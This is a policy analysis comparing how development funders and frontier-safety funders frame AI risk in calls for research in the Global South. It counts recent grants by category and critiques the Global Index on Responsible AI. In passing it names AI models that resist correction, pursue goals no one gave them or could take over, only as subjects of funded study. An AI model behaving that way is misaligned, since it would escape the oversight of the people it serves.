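On frontier safety, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call run with the funder Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Most grants are between $100,000 and $2 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, issued a *Request for proposals* on AI governance. It typically prefers to start a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year. According to Granted AI, a grant directory, applications closed in January 2026.

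The fourth call, the Volkswagen Foundation's *Change! Fellowships* (2026), belongs to neither group and sets no AI topic. But an earlier round funded a project on African values in AI governance, which gives some idea of what researchers propose when a funder has not described the problem of AI.

| Call | Problem named | Who and where | What applicants must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRC | AI may deepen inequality | Lead organisation registered in a listed African country; research on sub-Saharan Africa | Evidence that policymakers can use, with analysis of gender, disability and inclusion |
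| Astralis Foundation | Advanced AI could bring new weapons, unchecked power, human disempowerment or extinction | "Middle powers"; ten countries named as examples, with no fixed list | Ways for these countries to gain influence over AI and use it for safety |
| Open Philanthropy | Misuse or loss of control could cause a catastrophe | Anyone, in any country | A plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk |
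| Volkswagen Foundation | Society faces several crises and must change | Lead researcher employed in Germany; partners may be abroad | Research on social change with one to three partners outside academia |

IDRC mentions a range of dangers, including bias, job losses, surveillance, disinformation and large models' energy use. But it asks for evidence on inequality under all four of its themes: labour, productivity, poverty and what it calls "AI colonialism". It also criticises most existing research on AI and labour markets for being speculative or relying on evidence from the Global North. Anyone proposing to study AI systems more capable than today's would also have to answer that criticism.

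IDRC asks about AI's current effects and those in the "short- to medium-term", the same horizon that Smith and Neupane chose for its 2018 white paper. That horizon now covers more risks than it did then. Astralis Foundation expects AI that can automate AI research to arrive within a decade, and Open Philanthropy thought that AI could cause catastrophic harm within about 15 years. A development funder that believed these forecasts could include loss of control without changing its horizon.

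The two groups are closest on dependence. IDRC worries that a few countries and firms host most of the infrastructure AI needs, and that African countries will end up consuming AI rather than producing it. Astralis argues that a country without reliable access to the most capable AI may lose its economic relevance and its sovereignty. Both funders might be interested in a study of what South Africa could do if an American company cut off its access. The applicant would write about colonialism and women's livelihoods for IDRC and about bargaining power for Astralis, but could do much the same research with either grant.

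### Where applicants can come from

Astralis Foundation names ten countries as examples of middle powers, all of them rich: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It also includes blocs like the European Union. It says it has no fixed list and will consider good proposals from other plausible middle powers.

Astralis probably chose its examples because it is looking for influence over how others build AI. It mentions countries' positions in the supply chains for chips and robots, their capital and markets, their diplomatic weight and their technical talent. Rich countries tend to have more of all of these. India and Brazil could make a good case on market size and diplomacy, but Ghana would find it much harder. Astralis also says AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it,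 which may discourage a researcher in Vietnam.

So a researcher in India can apply, but must first persuade Astralis that India qualifies, which a Dutch applicant does not have to do for the Netherlands. The aid rule puts a similar extra burden on a Ugandan who wants to study loss of control.

IDRC, by contrast, lets a British or Canadian institute join a consortium of up to five organisations, but only an organisation from a listed African country can lead it. IDRC also gives preference to projects led by researchers from the Global South. The lead organisation receives the money and signs the agreement, but it can't choose its subject freely because IDRC has already chosen the themes.

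Open Philanthropy did not restrict applications by country, although organisations without charitable status under American law needed extra checks. It generally preferred applicants who worked with an established research institution and had a record of high-quality research, but it could make exceptions for well-designed projects, especially if the applicant had experienced advisers. Most of the fellowships and courses it listed as examples of training it might fund were American or British. So a policy institute in Dhaka that was new to frontier risk could apply, but would start at a disadvantage.

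### The concern that every proposal must address

IDRC tells applicants that "gender-blind proposals will not be considered." Gender or inclusion also features in its scoring criteria for relevance (30% of the marks), research quality (25%) and the team (15%). It is one of several items under each criterion, so a proposal that treated it as an afterthought would lose some marks under all three. Applicants also have up to 500 of their 3,900 words for a section on gender, disability and inclusion, compared with 1,200 for the research problem, methods and data.

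Open Philanthropy similarly was not seeking governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks", and its first criterion was whether a project had a plausible strategy for reducing those risks. It told applicants that familiarity with its general perspective would probably improve their chances, and gave them a reading list that included essays on how AI might take over. It also expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff, so applicants could argue that catastrophe was unlikely, but they still had to address it.

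IDRC and Open Philanthropy have each required proposals to address a particular concern, whatever their topic. These requirements may matter more than the funders' lists of topics, which are somewhat open. IDRC accepts questions it hasn't listed if they fit its themes, and Open Philanthropy said it would consider exceptional proposals outside its six subject areas if they helped reduce catastrophic risk.

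A concern that a funder makes compulsory can change a study's design even when the topic stays the same. Suppose a team wants to know whether AI raises output in small Kenyan firms. IDRC would require it to plan to collect separate figures for women, young people and people with disabilities, which needs a larger sample and leaves less money for following the firms over several years. The team would learn more about who gains from AI and less about how long the gains last. Most people would call this effect of the funder's framing an improvement.

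The required outputs differ too. IDRC's grantees must explain how policymakers will use their findings, join activities with other AI4D projects, and link their results to the programme's results framework. Dissemination and uptake account for 10% of the marks. Open Philanthropy also liked research with policy implications, but it was just as interested in the policies of AI companies. One of its six subject areas covered measures that frontier companies could adopt, such as external audits and incident reporting. Few such companies operate in Africa, so a researcher there would be writing for companies on another continent.

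The applications take very different amounts of work. Astralis and Open Philanthropy both designed their first form to take about an hour for someone who already has a project in mind. IDRC asks for a concept note with nine sections, signed letters of commitment and a budget, and shortlisted teams then write a full proposal. Even the unsuccessful applicants in Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study changed direction. If the work of applying is part of the reason, IDRC's process would probably redirect more researchers than a one-hour form would.

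### Do both groups steer?

Development funders tend to start from topics, and IDRC even suggests individual research questions. Astralis starts from severe risks and then looks for projects that might reduce them. The difference is one of degree, because Astralis also groups the projects it wants under five headings, from recognising the stakes to growing the field, and IDRC has its own view of what could go wrong.

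A hypothetical team at a university in Nairobi wants to measure how AI is changing call-centre jobs. The project would fit IDRC's labour theme very closely, and IDRC cites research which found that 40% of tasks in Africa's outsourcing industry were at risk of automation. Open Philanthropy would have ruled the project out unless the team could connect it to a catastrophe.

A second team wants to test whether advanced models resist correction. None of IDRC's four themes covers this, and IDRC expects teams to have expertise in social science and digital governance. The team would fit Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* better, a 2025 technical call about the risk that AI systems might "pursue goals that no one gave them".

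The third team wants to plan what Kenya should do if its hospitals come to depend on a foreign AI model that its makers can no longer control. The team could send this proposal to either funder after some rewriting. For IDRC, it would need to stress dependence on foreign technology and ask which patients would lose care. For Open Philanthropy, it would need to show that the plan could help in a global disaster.

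The first two teams know where to apply, and a call's wording is unlikely to change their plans while both funders have money. The third team could end up doing either of two rather different studies. This is consistent with Myers's finding that scientists mostly enter calls close to their existing work, and it suggests that wording is most likely to steer projects that lie between the funders' interests. If only IDRC were funding research in Kenya, the second team would also face pressure to change its plans.

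Some calls don't fit the division into two groups. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited applications from around the world for projects to improve health and incomes if AI transforms the economy. The call offers $10 million to $30 million in total, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026), a notice in a grant directory. Deena Mousa, the programme officer who announced it, wrote that the organisation would judge grants by their expected effect on health and economic prosperity. The call combines ordinary development goals with the expectation of very capable AI that is usually found in frontier-risk research. The call-centre team might have a good chance of funding if it studied the effects of AI taking over most of the work.

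Foundations also fund work on labour and culture in the United States, where companies build many of the most capable models. In September 2026, a group of ten philanthropies published Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, which offers $10 million for community-led American projects on education, labour and the arts. So interest in these subjects does not come only from aid agencies or from the way they see poor countries. The difference is that an American researcher who finds this call too narrow has many other funders to try.

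A funding call can have little to do with risk, as the Gates Foundation's part in the AI4D partnership shows. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* reports that the foundation, Microsoft and AI4D's partners announced an open call, Lingua Africa, to fund community-controlled language infrastructure for healthcare, education, agriculture and public services. This is valuable to people whose languages AI models handle badly, but it would draw computer scientists towards building datasets and tools rather than studying what could go wrong with them.

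### An African AI project without an AI call

The Volkswagen Foundation's *New 'Change!' Projects Use Research to Shape Change* lists eight projects that won a total of €14.4 million. One, which received about €1.9 million, will study how African countries can gain more say in the rules for AI. Another will test a talking bench that encourages strangers to chat, and a third will introduce bamboo farming to older people's clubs in Vietnam.

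Dennis Redeker of the University of Bremen leads this project with civil society partners, including groups in Accra and Lagos. *Fostering Digital Pan-Africanism in AI Governance through Evidence and Action*, a page from his research centre, ZeMKI, describes surveys in ten African countries, an analysis of hundreds of policy documents, and workshops with civil society groups. The team wants African countries to govern AI together, based on their own values and human rights, and to resist what it calls "digital colonialism".

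These aims would fit easily under IDRC's fourth theme, but the Volkswagen Foundation had not asked for them. Its 2026 rules allow topics from all disciplines as long as the research concerns social change. *Volkswagen Foundation*, a notice from the German university FAU about an earlier round, also describes the scheme as open to all disciplines. Researchers therefore do propose work on AI, rights and inclusion in Africa when no funder has set that topic, which supports the explanation that they already care about it.

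One project is weak evidence, though, and the scheme's rules favoured some kinds of project over others. Applicants had to involve partners from outside academia, and for AI governance in Africa the obvious partners are groups that campaign for media freedom and digital rights. Someone who wanted to run experiments on advanced models would have struggled to explain what such partners could contribute. The lead applicant also had to work in Germany, so the project is better evidence of what German academics and their African partners propose together than of what a researcher in Accra would choose alone.

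### What happens between the call and the award

Funders sometimes revise a call in response to the people they hoped to reach. Lin and colleagues report that Wellcome received fewer South African applications than it expected for its first mental health data prize. It held feedback sessions and then gave a large role in the next African prize to the African Population and Health Research Center, a regional partner. The revised call had a longer timetable, a review of African research, and a person with experience of mental illness on the selection panel. Someone who read only the final text could not tell whether Wellcome or people in Africa had contributed a given part.

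IDRC also consulted before writing its 2025 call. The consultancy Genesis Analytics spent five months identifying research gaps, partly through interviews, and its findings shaped the detailed questions. But IDRC had commissioned a study of AI's social and economic effects, so interviewees could influence the questions within that subject much more easily than the subject itself. The study was not designed to find out whether any of them thought Africa most needed research on loss of control.

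In an annex on gender, IDRC warns applicants that adding "especially women and marginalized groups" after each objective is not enough. Presumably, past applicants have done this, so relabelling seems common enough to annoy reviewers, and IDRC's reviewers try to catch it. A researcher who can't get away with new wording has to change the project or apply elsewhere, so strict reviewing could allow a funder's framing to steer what researchers study.

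A funder can also change which proposals it selects without changing the text of its call. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy kept the same six subject areas but announced that strong applications had overwhelmed its staff, and that it would reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. The higher bar may have affected all applicants equally, or it may have most hurt those without a well-known institution behind them, who needed a reviewer with time to look closely.

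The most useful document would be a list of all proposals submitted, with the reviewers' scores. The Volkswagen Foundation received just under 140 applications in one recent round of its scheme. If ten of them concerned frontier risks and all ten failed, the foundation's reviewers would have narrowed the range of risks studied. If none concerned frontier risks, the explanation would lie with the applicants. The list would still omit researchers who read the rules, decided their idea would not fit, and never applied.

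## Where the grants went

Funders rarely publish the proposals they turn down, but many publish the grants they make, often with the amount and a short description. These records show whether a funder that asks for responsible AI ends up paying for rights-and-inclusion research. AI4D funds a fair amount of it, but seems to fund more projects that build AI tools for health and other services. It funds almost nothing that clearly concerns frontier risk.

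### What AI4D pays for

The fullest account of the portfolio is the annual review that FCDO completed in April 2025, a year into the current £63.6 million phase. AI4D added 34 projects that year, 19 of them new and 15 continued from the earlier phase that IDRC ran with Sweden. FCDO and IDRC together spent £7.5 million. FCDO doesn't appear to have published a review since, so some of this may be out of date.

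Much of the money goes first to institutions, some of which pass it on in smaller grants. FCDO counted 12 university laboratories in 11 countries: two in Senegal and one each in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mali, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. The Ethiopian and Nigerian laboratories had not yet opened. Three policy hubs, in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa, advise governments in their regions. Three innovation networks support work on farming, health and gender, and other health networks extend to Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

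Health dominates the results so far. By March 2025 FCDO had counted 57 AI innovations for health, one for farming, one for gender, disability and inclusion, and none for education or climate. This is partly because AI4D took over existing health networks from another IDRC programme, while most of the other networks were still choosing projects, and because health was the only one of these subjects with a target for the year. But health was also the most common subject among the six datasets that grantees released. Three concerned health, and the other three concerned farming, energy and languages. The year's two peer-reviewed articles were about farming in Africa and healthcare in South Asia.

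Most of these projects build AI tools. One team made a chatbot that gives young Kenyans information about HIV, and a student in Uganda trained a model to predict miscarriages. AI4D treats such work as responsible AI because it expects designers to include people who are usually left out of technology. But a chatbot about HIV is not research on bias, surveillance or loss of control.

AI4D's *Projects Overview* lists 19 first-phase projects, eight of which have "responsible" in their titles. Several of those eight are laboratories or policy centres that could study almost anything, so counting titles doesn't show which risks they study. Five other titles mention climate, gender, farming, maternal health or education. None of the 19 titles contains "safety" or "security".

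In its review, FCDO describes no projects that study severe harm from the most capable models. The closest is a network on pandemic preparedness, which includes a Ghanaian project to identify mosquito species from the sound of their wings. Better disease surveillance would help in an outbreak that someone caused with AI's help, but the network studies AI as a tool against disease, not as a possible cause of it. In the first phase, AI4D also gave CAD 1.2 million to Research ICT Africa, a South African policy institute, for work that treated cybersecurity as one of several global public goods. The institute was to examine these goods through "a legal and rights-based analysis".

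The clearest candidate for frontier-risk research came in October 2025, when Britain and Canada announced an African hub on AI safety, peace and security at the University of Cape Town. According to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, the hub will bring African priorities into global debates about AI safety and strengthen democracy, peace and inclusive development. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* says the hub will also develop tools for detecting risks in several African languages. Neither announcement mentions loss of control or biological or cyber attacks, although the phrase "safety and security risks" could cover all of them. IDRC has since counted 13 AI4D laboratories in Africa, and the Cape Town hub is the only one known to have safety in its name.

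### Does joint funding narrow the choice?

The AI for Development (AI4D) Funders Collaborative has grown since USAID left. Its listed members now also include Japan's aid agency, Community Jameel and Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds frontier models. The collaborative puts its members' commitments at more than $100 million. Their shared definition of responsible AI is close to IDRC's, with inequality and exclusion as the main risks. Their working groups, called sprints, cover local languages, computing power, gender and inclusion, evaluation, and agriculture.

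The members also try to resolve overlaps in what they fund, which can deprive an unusual applicant of a second chance. Suppose three funders each have a 20% chance of accepting a proposal about AI-aided attacks on mobile money. If their decisions are independent, the applicant's chance of at least one grant is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the three make one joint decision, the chance falls to 20%.

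But these funders' judgments are probably far from independent. If all three would reject a proposal for the same reason, the applicant has no better chance applying to each separately than applying to a joint fund. Pooling narrows the range of projects funded only where the funders would otherwise have disagreed. Since they all see inequality as the main problem, pooling probably makes little difference to research on loss of control. It could matter more for a project on development that one funder likes and the others find dull.

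Funders still award most of the money separately. The joint funds are fairly small: $10 million for African languages, according to Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*, and just over CAD 5 million for the evidence alliance with Community Jameel. The alliance will test which AI tools work and who benefits from them.

A shared database may have more influence. FCDO reports that AI4D has compiled the early-stage innovations that IDRC, GIZ, the Gates Foundation and USAID had already funded, so that members can find projects worth expanding. One small grant therefore makes a team visible to several larger funders, but teams whose ideas suited none of them at the start are not in the database and fall further behind with each round of follow-on money.

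### What frontier-safety funders have granted

Nobody seems to have published a total for frontier-safety grants to groups in Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia. The few examples below are not a full list but give some idea of the amounts.

Open Philanthropy recommended $212,510 over two years for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales to support AI Risk Explorer, a website about AI risk scenarios for policymakers and researchers. The grant may not belong in a Latin American total, because policymakers anywhere could use the website. The full amount is equal to less than 0.5% of the about $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave for AI safety in 2023.

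The foundation has also paid for AI safety scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires, where students work with established researchers. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*, a copy of the grant record, lists the award under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, so someone who searched only the foundation's AI programme could miss it.

A cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town costs about $20,500 per fellow. *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, reports funding for six fellows, or about $123,000, and room for up to nine more. The organisers hope to shape the African AI safety research agenda and inform the direction of the new hub at the University of Cape Town. If they succeed, private donors will have influenced a hub funded by British and Canadian aid, and the hub's own grant records would not show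 that influence.

Groups in rich countries outside the major hubs have received larger sums. Open Philanthropy recommended $2 million over two years for Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and $580,236 for Good Ancestors, which campaigns for policies against catastrophic risks in Australia. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety group in the San Francisco Bay Area, runs on a $36 million grant. That is about 170 times the grant to the Observatorio.

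Open Philanthropy also recommended $3.3 million for Sinergia Animal, which works on farm animal welfare in Southeast Asia and Latin America, so distance and paperwork can't be the main reason for the gap. The foundation may have searched less thoroughly for AI safety groups in these regions, or there may have been few to find. The grant records are equally consistent with both explanations.

The difference in scale affects researchers whatever its cause. In its first year, AI4D spent more than 40 times the amount of the Observatorio's grant. A young researcher in Kampala or Dakar is much more likely to meet someone funded by AI4D than someone with a grant from a frontier-safety funder.

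### A rule for sorting grants

Comparing portfolios requires a rule that two people could apply separately with mostly the same results. The rule used here sorts each AI grant by the work in its description:

- **Rights and inclusion:** the work studies or tries to reduce harm or exclusion from AI in use, including bias, surveillance, lost jobs and missing languages.
- **Frontier risk:** the work studies or tries to reduce severe harm from the most capable models, or trains people to do so.
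- **Both:** the description commits the grantee to some work on each.
- **Neither:** the grant pays for an AI tool, for computers or for general training in AI.

Policy grants often name no particular harm, and the rule then classifies them by the funder's own definition. A vague governance grant from IDRC therefore counts as rights and inclusion. The same description from Coefficient Giving would count as frontier risk, because Coefficient's programme on transformative AI supports technical safety, governance and training people for both. This is the weakest part of the rule, because it assumes that grantees do what their funders have in mind and would miss work that had only been relabelled to suit the funder.

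A grant in Kenya shows why the description matters more than the title. Ford Foundation's *Core support to Building Trust, Safety and Inclusion in Governance* (2025) records $3 million for the Institute of Public Finance Kenya. The full title also refers to rapid technological change, so a keyword search for safety and technology would find it. But the foundation files the grant under civic participation, international affairs and technology, with no mention of AI, so it should not be counted. Counting it as AI safety would add 14 times the amount of the Observatorio's grant to the total.

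The other grant is much smaller. The Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) records $50,000 for one month's work coordinating "responsible artificial intelligence solutions" in health, farming, education and other fields. Despite the word "responsible", the grant's purpose is to help people use AI tools, so under the rule it fits neither category.

### Twelve grants, counted several ways

Applying the rule to 12 recent IDRC grants shows how much the results depend on the counting method. The grants are not a random sample and leave out AI4D's health networks. Including those networks would probably raise the share of grants that fall under neither heading.

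Seven grants, all from IDRC, count as rights and inclusion. The *Asia AI4D Observatory* supports policy research on responsible AI, and the *AI4D labs coordination hub for Asia* will set up three laboratories for research on responsible and inclusive AI. The *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* mentors African innovators on ethics. The *African Growth and AI Network* studies jobs, productivity and inequality, and the *RobotsMali AI4D Lab* addresses the language problem in the Sahel. Another project evaluates AI tools with inclusive benefits in mind. The seventh, a small policy grant called *AI and digital governance*, counts only because of the funder's definition.

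Four grants fit neither category. The largest by far, IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*, gives African researchers access to the specialised processors that AI needs. The other three, also from IDRC, are for general university laboratories: the *Makerere University Artificial Intelligence for Development Research Lab* in Uganda, *AI4D-FCDO Labs* in Rwanda, and the *AI Living Lab for Innovative and Viable Ethical Policies and Systems* in Senegal. Another coder might classify the Senegalese laboratory differently because its title mentions ethics, but its description begins with growth and national sovereignty.

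This report counts the remaining grant, to the Cape Town safety hub, under both frontier risk and rights and inclusion. A strict coder would count it only under rights and inclusion, because the announcements mention no frontier risk, but we include it in both to avoid understating frontier-risk funding. The announcements also give no budget, so the calculation assumes CAD 1 million, the top of the CAD 0.5 million to CAD 1 million range for the other single-university laboratories in this sample.

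| Grant | Amount (CAD) | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Africa Compute Initiative | 8,373,900 | Neither |
| Asia AI4D Observatory | 2,998,300 | Rights and inclusion |
| Asian laboratories and hub | 2,932,300 | Rights and inclusion |
| Ethics and scaling laboratory | 1,977,900 | Rights and inclusion |
| African Growth and AI Network | 1,697,000 | Rights and inclusion |
| Evaluation of AI tools | 1,365,300 | Rights and inclusion |
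| Makerere laboratory | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| Rwanda laboratory | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| Cape Town safety hub | 1,000,000 (assumed) | Both |
| RobotsMali laboratory | 592,200 | Rights and inclusion |
| Senegal laboratory | 548,900 | Neither |
| AI and digital governance | 134,000 | Rights and inclusion |

The 12 grants total CAD 23,619,800. Seven of them (58%) are for rights and inclusion, and these account for CAD 11,697,000 (50% of the money). The next table shows how the shares change when a coder makes different choices.

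| Choice | Rights and inclusion, by number | Rights and inclusion, by money | Frontier risk, by number | Frontier risk, by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" kept separate | 58% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| "Both" moved to rights and inclusion | 67% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| "Both" moved to frontier risk | 58% | 50% | 8% | 4% |
| "Both" kept separate, computing moved to rights and inclusion | 67% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

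Reclassifying the Cape Town hub makes little difference, because frontier risk gets at most one grant in 12 and about 4% of the money. Reclassifying the computing grant matters far more. Fair access to AI is a subject of rights-and-inclusion research, so a coder could reasonably argue that processors for African universities belong in that category. Counting them there raises the category's share of the money from half to 85%.

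The computing grant is also the most likely to help someone study frontier risk, because a laboratory could use the same processors to test whether a model resists correction or to translate textbooks. It is therefore hard to tell from the grant's category how it will affect which topics are studied.

If the Observatorio's grant of roughly CAD 300,000 were added, frontier risk would account for one grant in 13 but only about 1% of the money. Frontier-safety grants in these regions tend to be small, so they look more important when counted by number than by money. The number may be the better measure of who gets to choose a topic, since a small scholarship can start a career as well as a large one.

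### Less aid, and the prospect of AI wealth

Funding has changed a great deal since FCDO's review. USAID was one of the original partners in IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* and had agreed to help fund a computing initiative. It has since left, but its departure did little to reduce the variety of framings among funders, because it had signed up to the same vision as the other partners.

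Britain is due to cut aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027, according to *FCDO Annual Report 2025 paints a bleak picture* (2025) by Bond, the network of British aid charities. Vota reports that FCDO has cut its bilateral aid to Africa by 56% from the 2024/25 level. Other donors have also cut aid, and the worldwide total fell by 23% in 2025, according to the *Annual report 2025-26* of ICAI, Britain's aid watchdog.

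It is unclear how much the cuts have affected AI4D. Bond's *New FCDO annual report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026) says that detailed figures have been scarce and that the government has declined requests for more. By April 2025 AI4D had received about £6.5 million of FCDO's £53 million. To spend the rest by March 2029, FCDO would have to pay an average of £11.6 million a year, nearly twice the first year's amount. If payments fall behind that schedule, outsiders may struggle to tell whether AI4D started slowly or had its funding cut.

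Politics may also limit who can receive the money in Asia. The Canadian government has barred its research funders from supporting people affiliated with named research organisations. FCDO notes that this could prevent IDRC from funding some institutions in the Indo-Pacific, and IDRC has been studying how many researchers there have such ties. The rule could remove a topic from the portfolio if the main experts on it work with a listed organisation.

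People who own shares in AI companies may soon give away far more than aid agencies are losing in AI funding. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. allAfrica's *Could Donated AI Wealth Plug SA's HIV Spending Gap?* (2026) says that Anthropic listed on 18 November 2026, at a valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion, and that OpenAI is likely to follow next year. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The same article cites a much higher estimate, that pledges connected with the two companies could reach $100 billion a year, so these projections are very uncertain.

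Even 0.2% of Berger's $40 billion would transform AI research in the Global South. It would come to $80 million a year, roughly AI4D's entire five-year budget. It would also be hard to spend well. FCDO already worries that a large influx of money for computing and African languages could overwhelm the few African institutions able to manage it.

The new donors may not favour frontier-risk research in these countries anyway, as early signs suggest that they will fund health. In October 2026 the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, approved a way for philanthropists to add to its malaria grants, which allAfrica presents as a first glimpse of the AI giving boom. GiveWell, an American charity that directs donations, aims to spend at least $2.5 billion of new money on malaria between 2027 and 2032. A donor enriched by frontier AI may thus pay for safety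 research in California and bed nets in Malawi, much as the British government divided its money at Bletchley.

Stan raises a different concern, that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. This dependence would affect a researcher in Nairobi as much as one in Berkeley. If the shares fell sharply, money for frontier-risk research could disappear just as a new group was hiring its first staff.

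### Have the topics changed?

AI4D's topics have shifted somewhat since early 2025, mainly towards computing power and evaluating AI tools. After Canada hosted the G7 in 2025, IDRC announced that the programme would support access to processors, data centres and cloud computing. Britain's separate programme on AI and scientific discovery concentrates on weather prediction, crop engineering and drug discovery. FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs* describes it as three to five projects with "small, targeted catalytic funding". These subjects fit well with FCDO's current priorities of health, climate and nature, which may help them keep their funding despite the cuts.

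The Cape Town hub is the only visible move towards AI safety. It was announced more than a year before Anthropic listed its shares, so the new AI wealth can't explain it. The hub's founders linked it to South Africa's presidency of the G20 and to African influence over global rules. No published grant so far shows a researcher in the Global South switching from rights and inclusion to frontier risk, or the reverse, because a funder arrived or left.

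The change of donors in 2024, when Britain replaced Sweden as IDRC's main partner, was a weak test of this. Both countries wanted much the same thing from AI4D, so grantees had little reason to change topic. They reported a smooth transition and "no major change in overall direction", according to FCDO, but grantees may hesitate to complain in a review that their funder writes.

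## Policy outputs: national AI strategies and the index that scores them

FCDO and IDRC want AI4D to change what governments do as well as what researchers study. They fund policy hubs and laboratories whose staff advise ministries, and FCDO reports that grantees helped draft six national AI strategies and one for the whole of Africa. They also fund the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores governments partly on documents like these, and AI4D counts higher scores as a sign of its success.

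### How the index works

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the index. The first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), scores 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa. It defines responsible AI as AI designed, developed, deployed and governed in a way that respects all human rights and upholds the principles of AI ethics.

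The index covers 19 thematic areas. Nine concern governance, including impact assessments, public procurement and redress for people harmed by AI. Seven concern human rights, including gender equality, children's rights, bias and labour protection. The other three are competition authorities, public sector skills and international cooperation.

In each area, the team looked for three kinds of evidence, called pillars. The first is government frameworks, which are laws, policies, strategies and guidelines. The second is government actions, which put a framework into practice or advance the area without one. The third is work by universities, civil society groups and companies. One researcher in each country answered 1,862 questions about the two years to November 2023, with 98 questions for each area.

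*Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025) reuses the index's data and describes how the team checked it. Researchers had to support each answer with evidence, which regional team leaders, outside reviewers and the core team then examined. The Global Center publishes the country-level data for free.

For the area that includes safety, *Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative* (Adams and Stone, 2025) allows researchers to count quite weak documents as frameworks, including guidelines and even draft policies, so a government can score for a policy it has not yet adopted.

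The team put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100, adjusted it with a coefficient for the country, and averaged the 19 areas within each pillar. The coefficients draw on World Bank and Freedom House ratings of matters such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression. The final score is

S = 0.4F + 0.4A + 0.2N,

where F is the adjusted score for government frameworks, A for government actions and N for non-state actors. An AI law therefore earns less in a country with weak courts. But no coefficient falls below 0.25, so every country keeps at least a quarter of its original points.

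Georgia scored 17.83 on the Global Index on Responsible AI and ranked 60th in the world, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024). The paper is by IDFI, a Georgian research group that coordinated the index's work in 12 countries. Georgia's total combines its scores for frameworks (28.30, weighted 40%), actions (7.93, weighted 40%) and non-state actors (16.69, weighted 20%).

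Georgia had no national AI policy. Some of its points came from an order by the president of its national bank, which applies only to finance but counted towards five of the nine governance areas. It also earned points from a data protection law that never mentions AI, because the law lets people contest decisions made by "automatic means". A country can therefore earn points from a few narrow documents, so a high framework score doesn't mean that its rules cover much of the economy.

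Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of frameworks, the conduct of large technology companies, or whether AI systems meet responsible AI standards. Kumar and colleagues add that relying on public documents may favour governments that publish a lot over governments whose policies work.

### Results in 2024 and 2026

In the index's first edition, 67% of countries scored 25 or less. About 39% had a national AI strategy, but few of these strategies covered many of the principles of responsible AI, and most were hard to enforce. Only 33 countries had a framework on labour and AI, and it was an enforceable law in only seven of them. Countries scored highest on international cooperation, largely because they got credit for adopting UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, as all 193 member states had done.

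The Global Center released the second edition in July 2026, covering 135 countries and the period from November 2023 to September 2025. It redesigned the index around five dimensions: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. The pillars are now AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. The new edition also distinguishes more clearly between having a policy and implementing it.

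The first-edition scores in the table come from Kumar and colleagues. The other figures come from the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which announced the second edition, and from Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026).

| Measure | First edition (2024) | Second edition (2026) |
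|---|---|---|
| Average score, Africa | 5.8 | 21.8 |
| Score, Netherlands | 86.2 | 69.6 |
| Score, United States | 72.8 | 53.3 |
| Average topics covered, Global South | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Average topics covered, Global North | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| Countries with a framework on gender and AI | 24 | 55 |
| Countries with a framework on labour and AI | 33 | 39 |

Africa's average score nearly quadrupled, while the Dutch score fell by almost 17 points. Dutch AI policy is very unlikely to have worsened that much while the European Union was adopting its AI Act. The new method probably explains much of the change in scores among high-scoring countries, and perhaps among low-scoring ones too.

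The number of topics that a country's policies cover is a better guide to real change. The Global Center emphasises that this number grew by 88% in the Global South and 35% in the Global North, but the North added 2.9 topics and the South 2.2, so the gap widened. Most of the South's growth was in non-binding frameworks, which make up 78% of its total, compared with 42% in the North. The Global Center found evidence of implementation for only 45% of the South's active frameworks.

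### Where safety and loss of control come in

Safety, accuracy and reliability formed one of the 19 areas in the first edition. Adams and Stone treat AI safety mainly as technical work to make systems run reliably, cause no new harm and not add to existing risks. An accurate system gives correct results, and a reliable one works properly over time and gives reproducible results. Their examples are all Japanese: guidelines on judging the reliability of AI in industrial plants, work on international standards, and an AI ethics office at Fujitsu. They want systems to stay safe when people misuse them, but they do not mention loss of control, or biological or cyber attacks.

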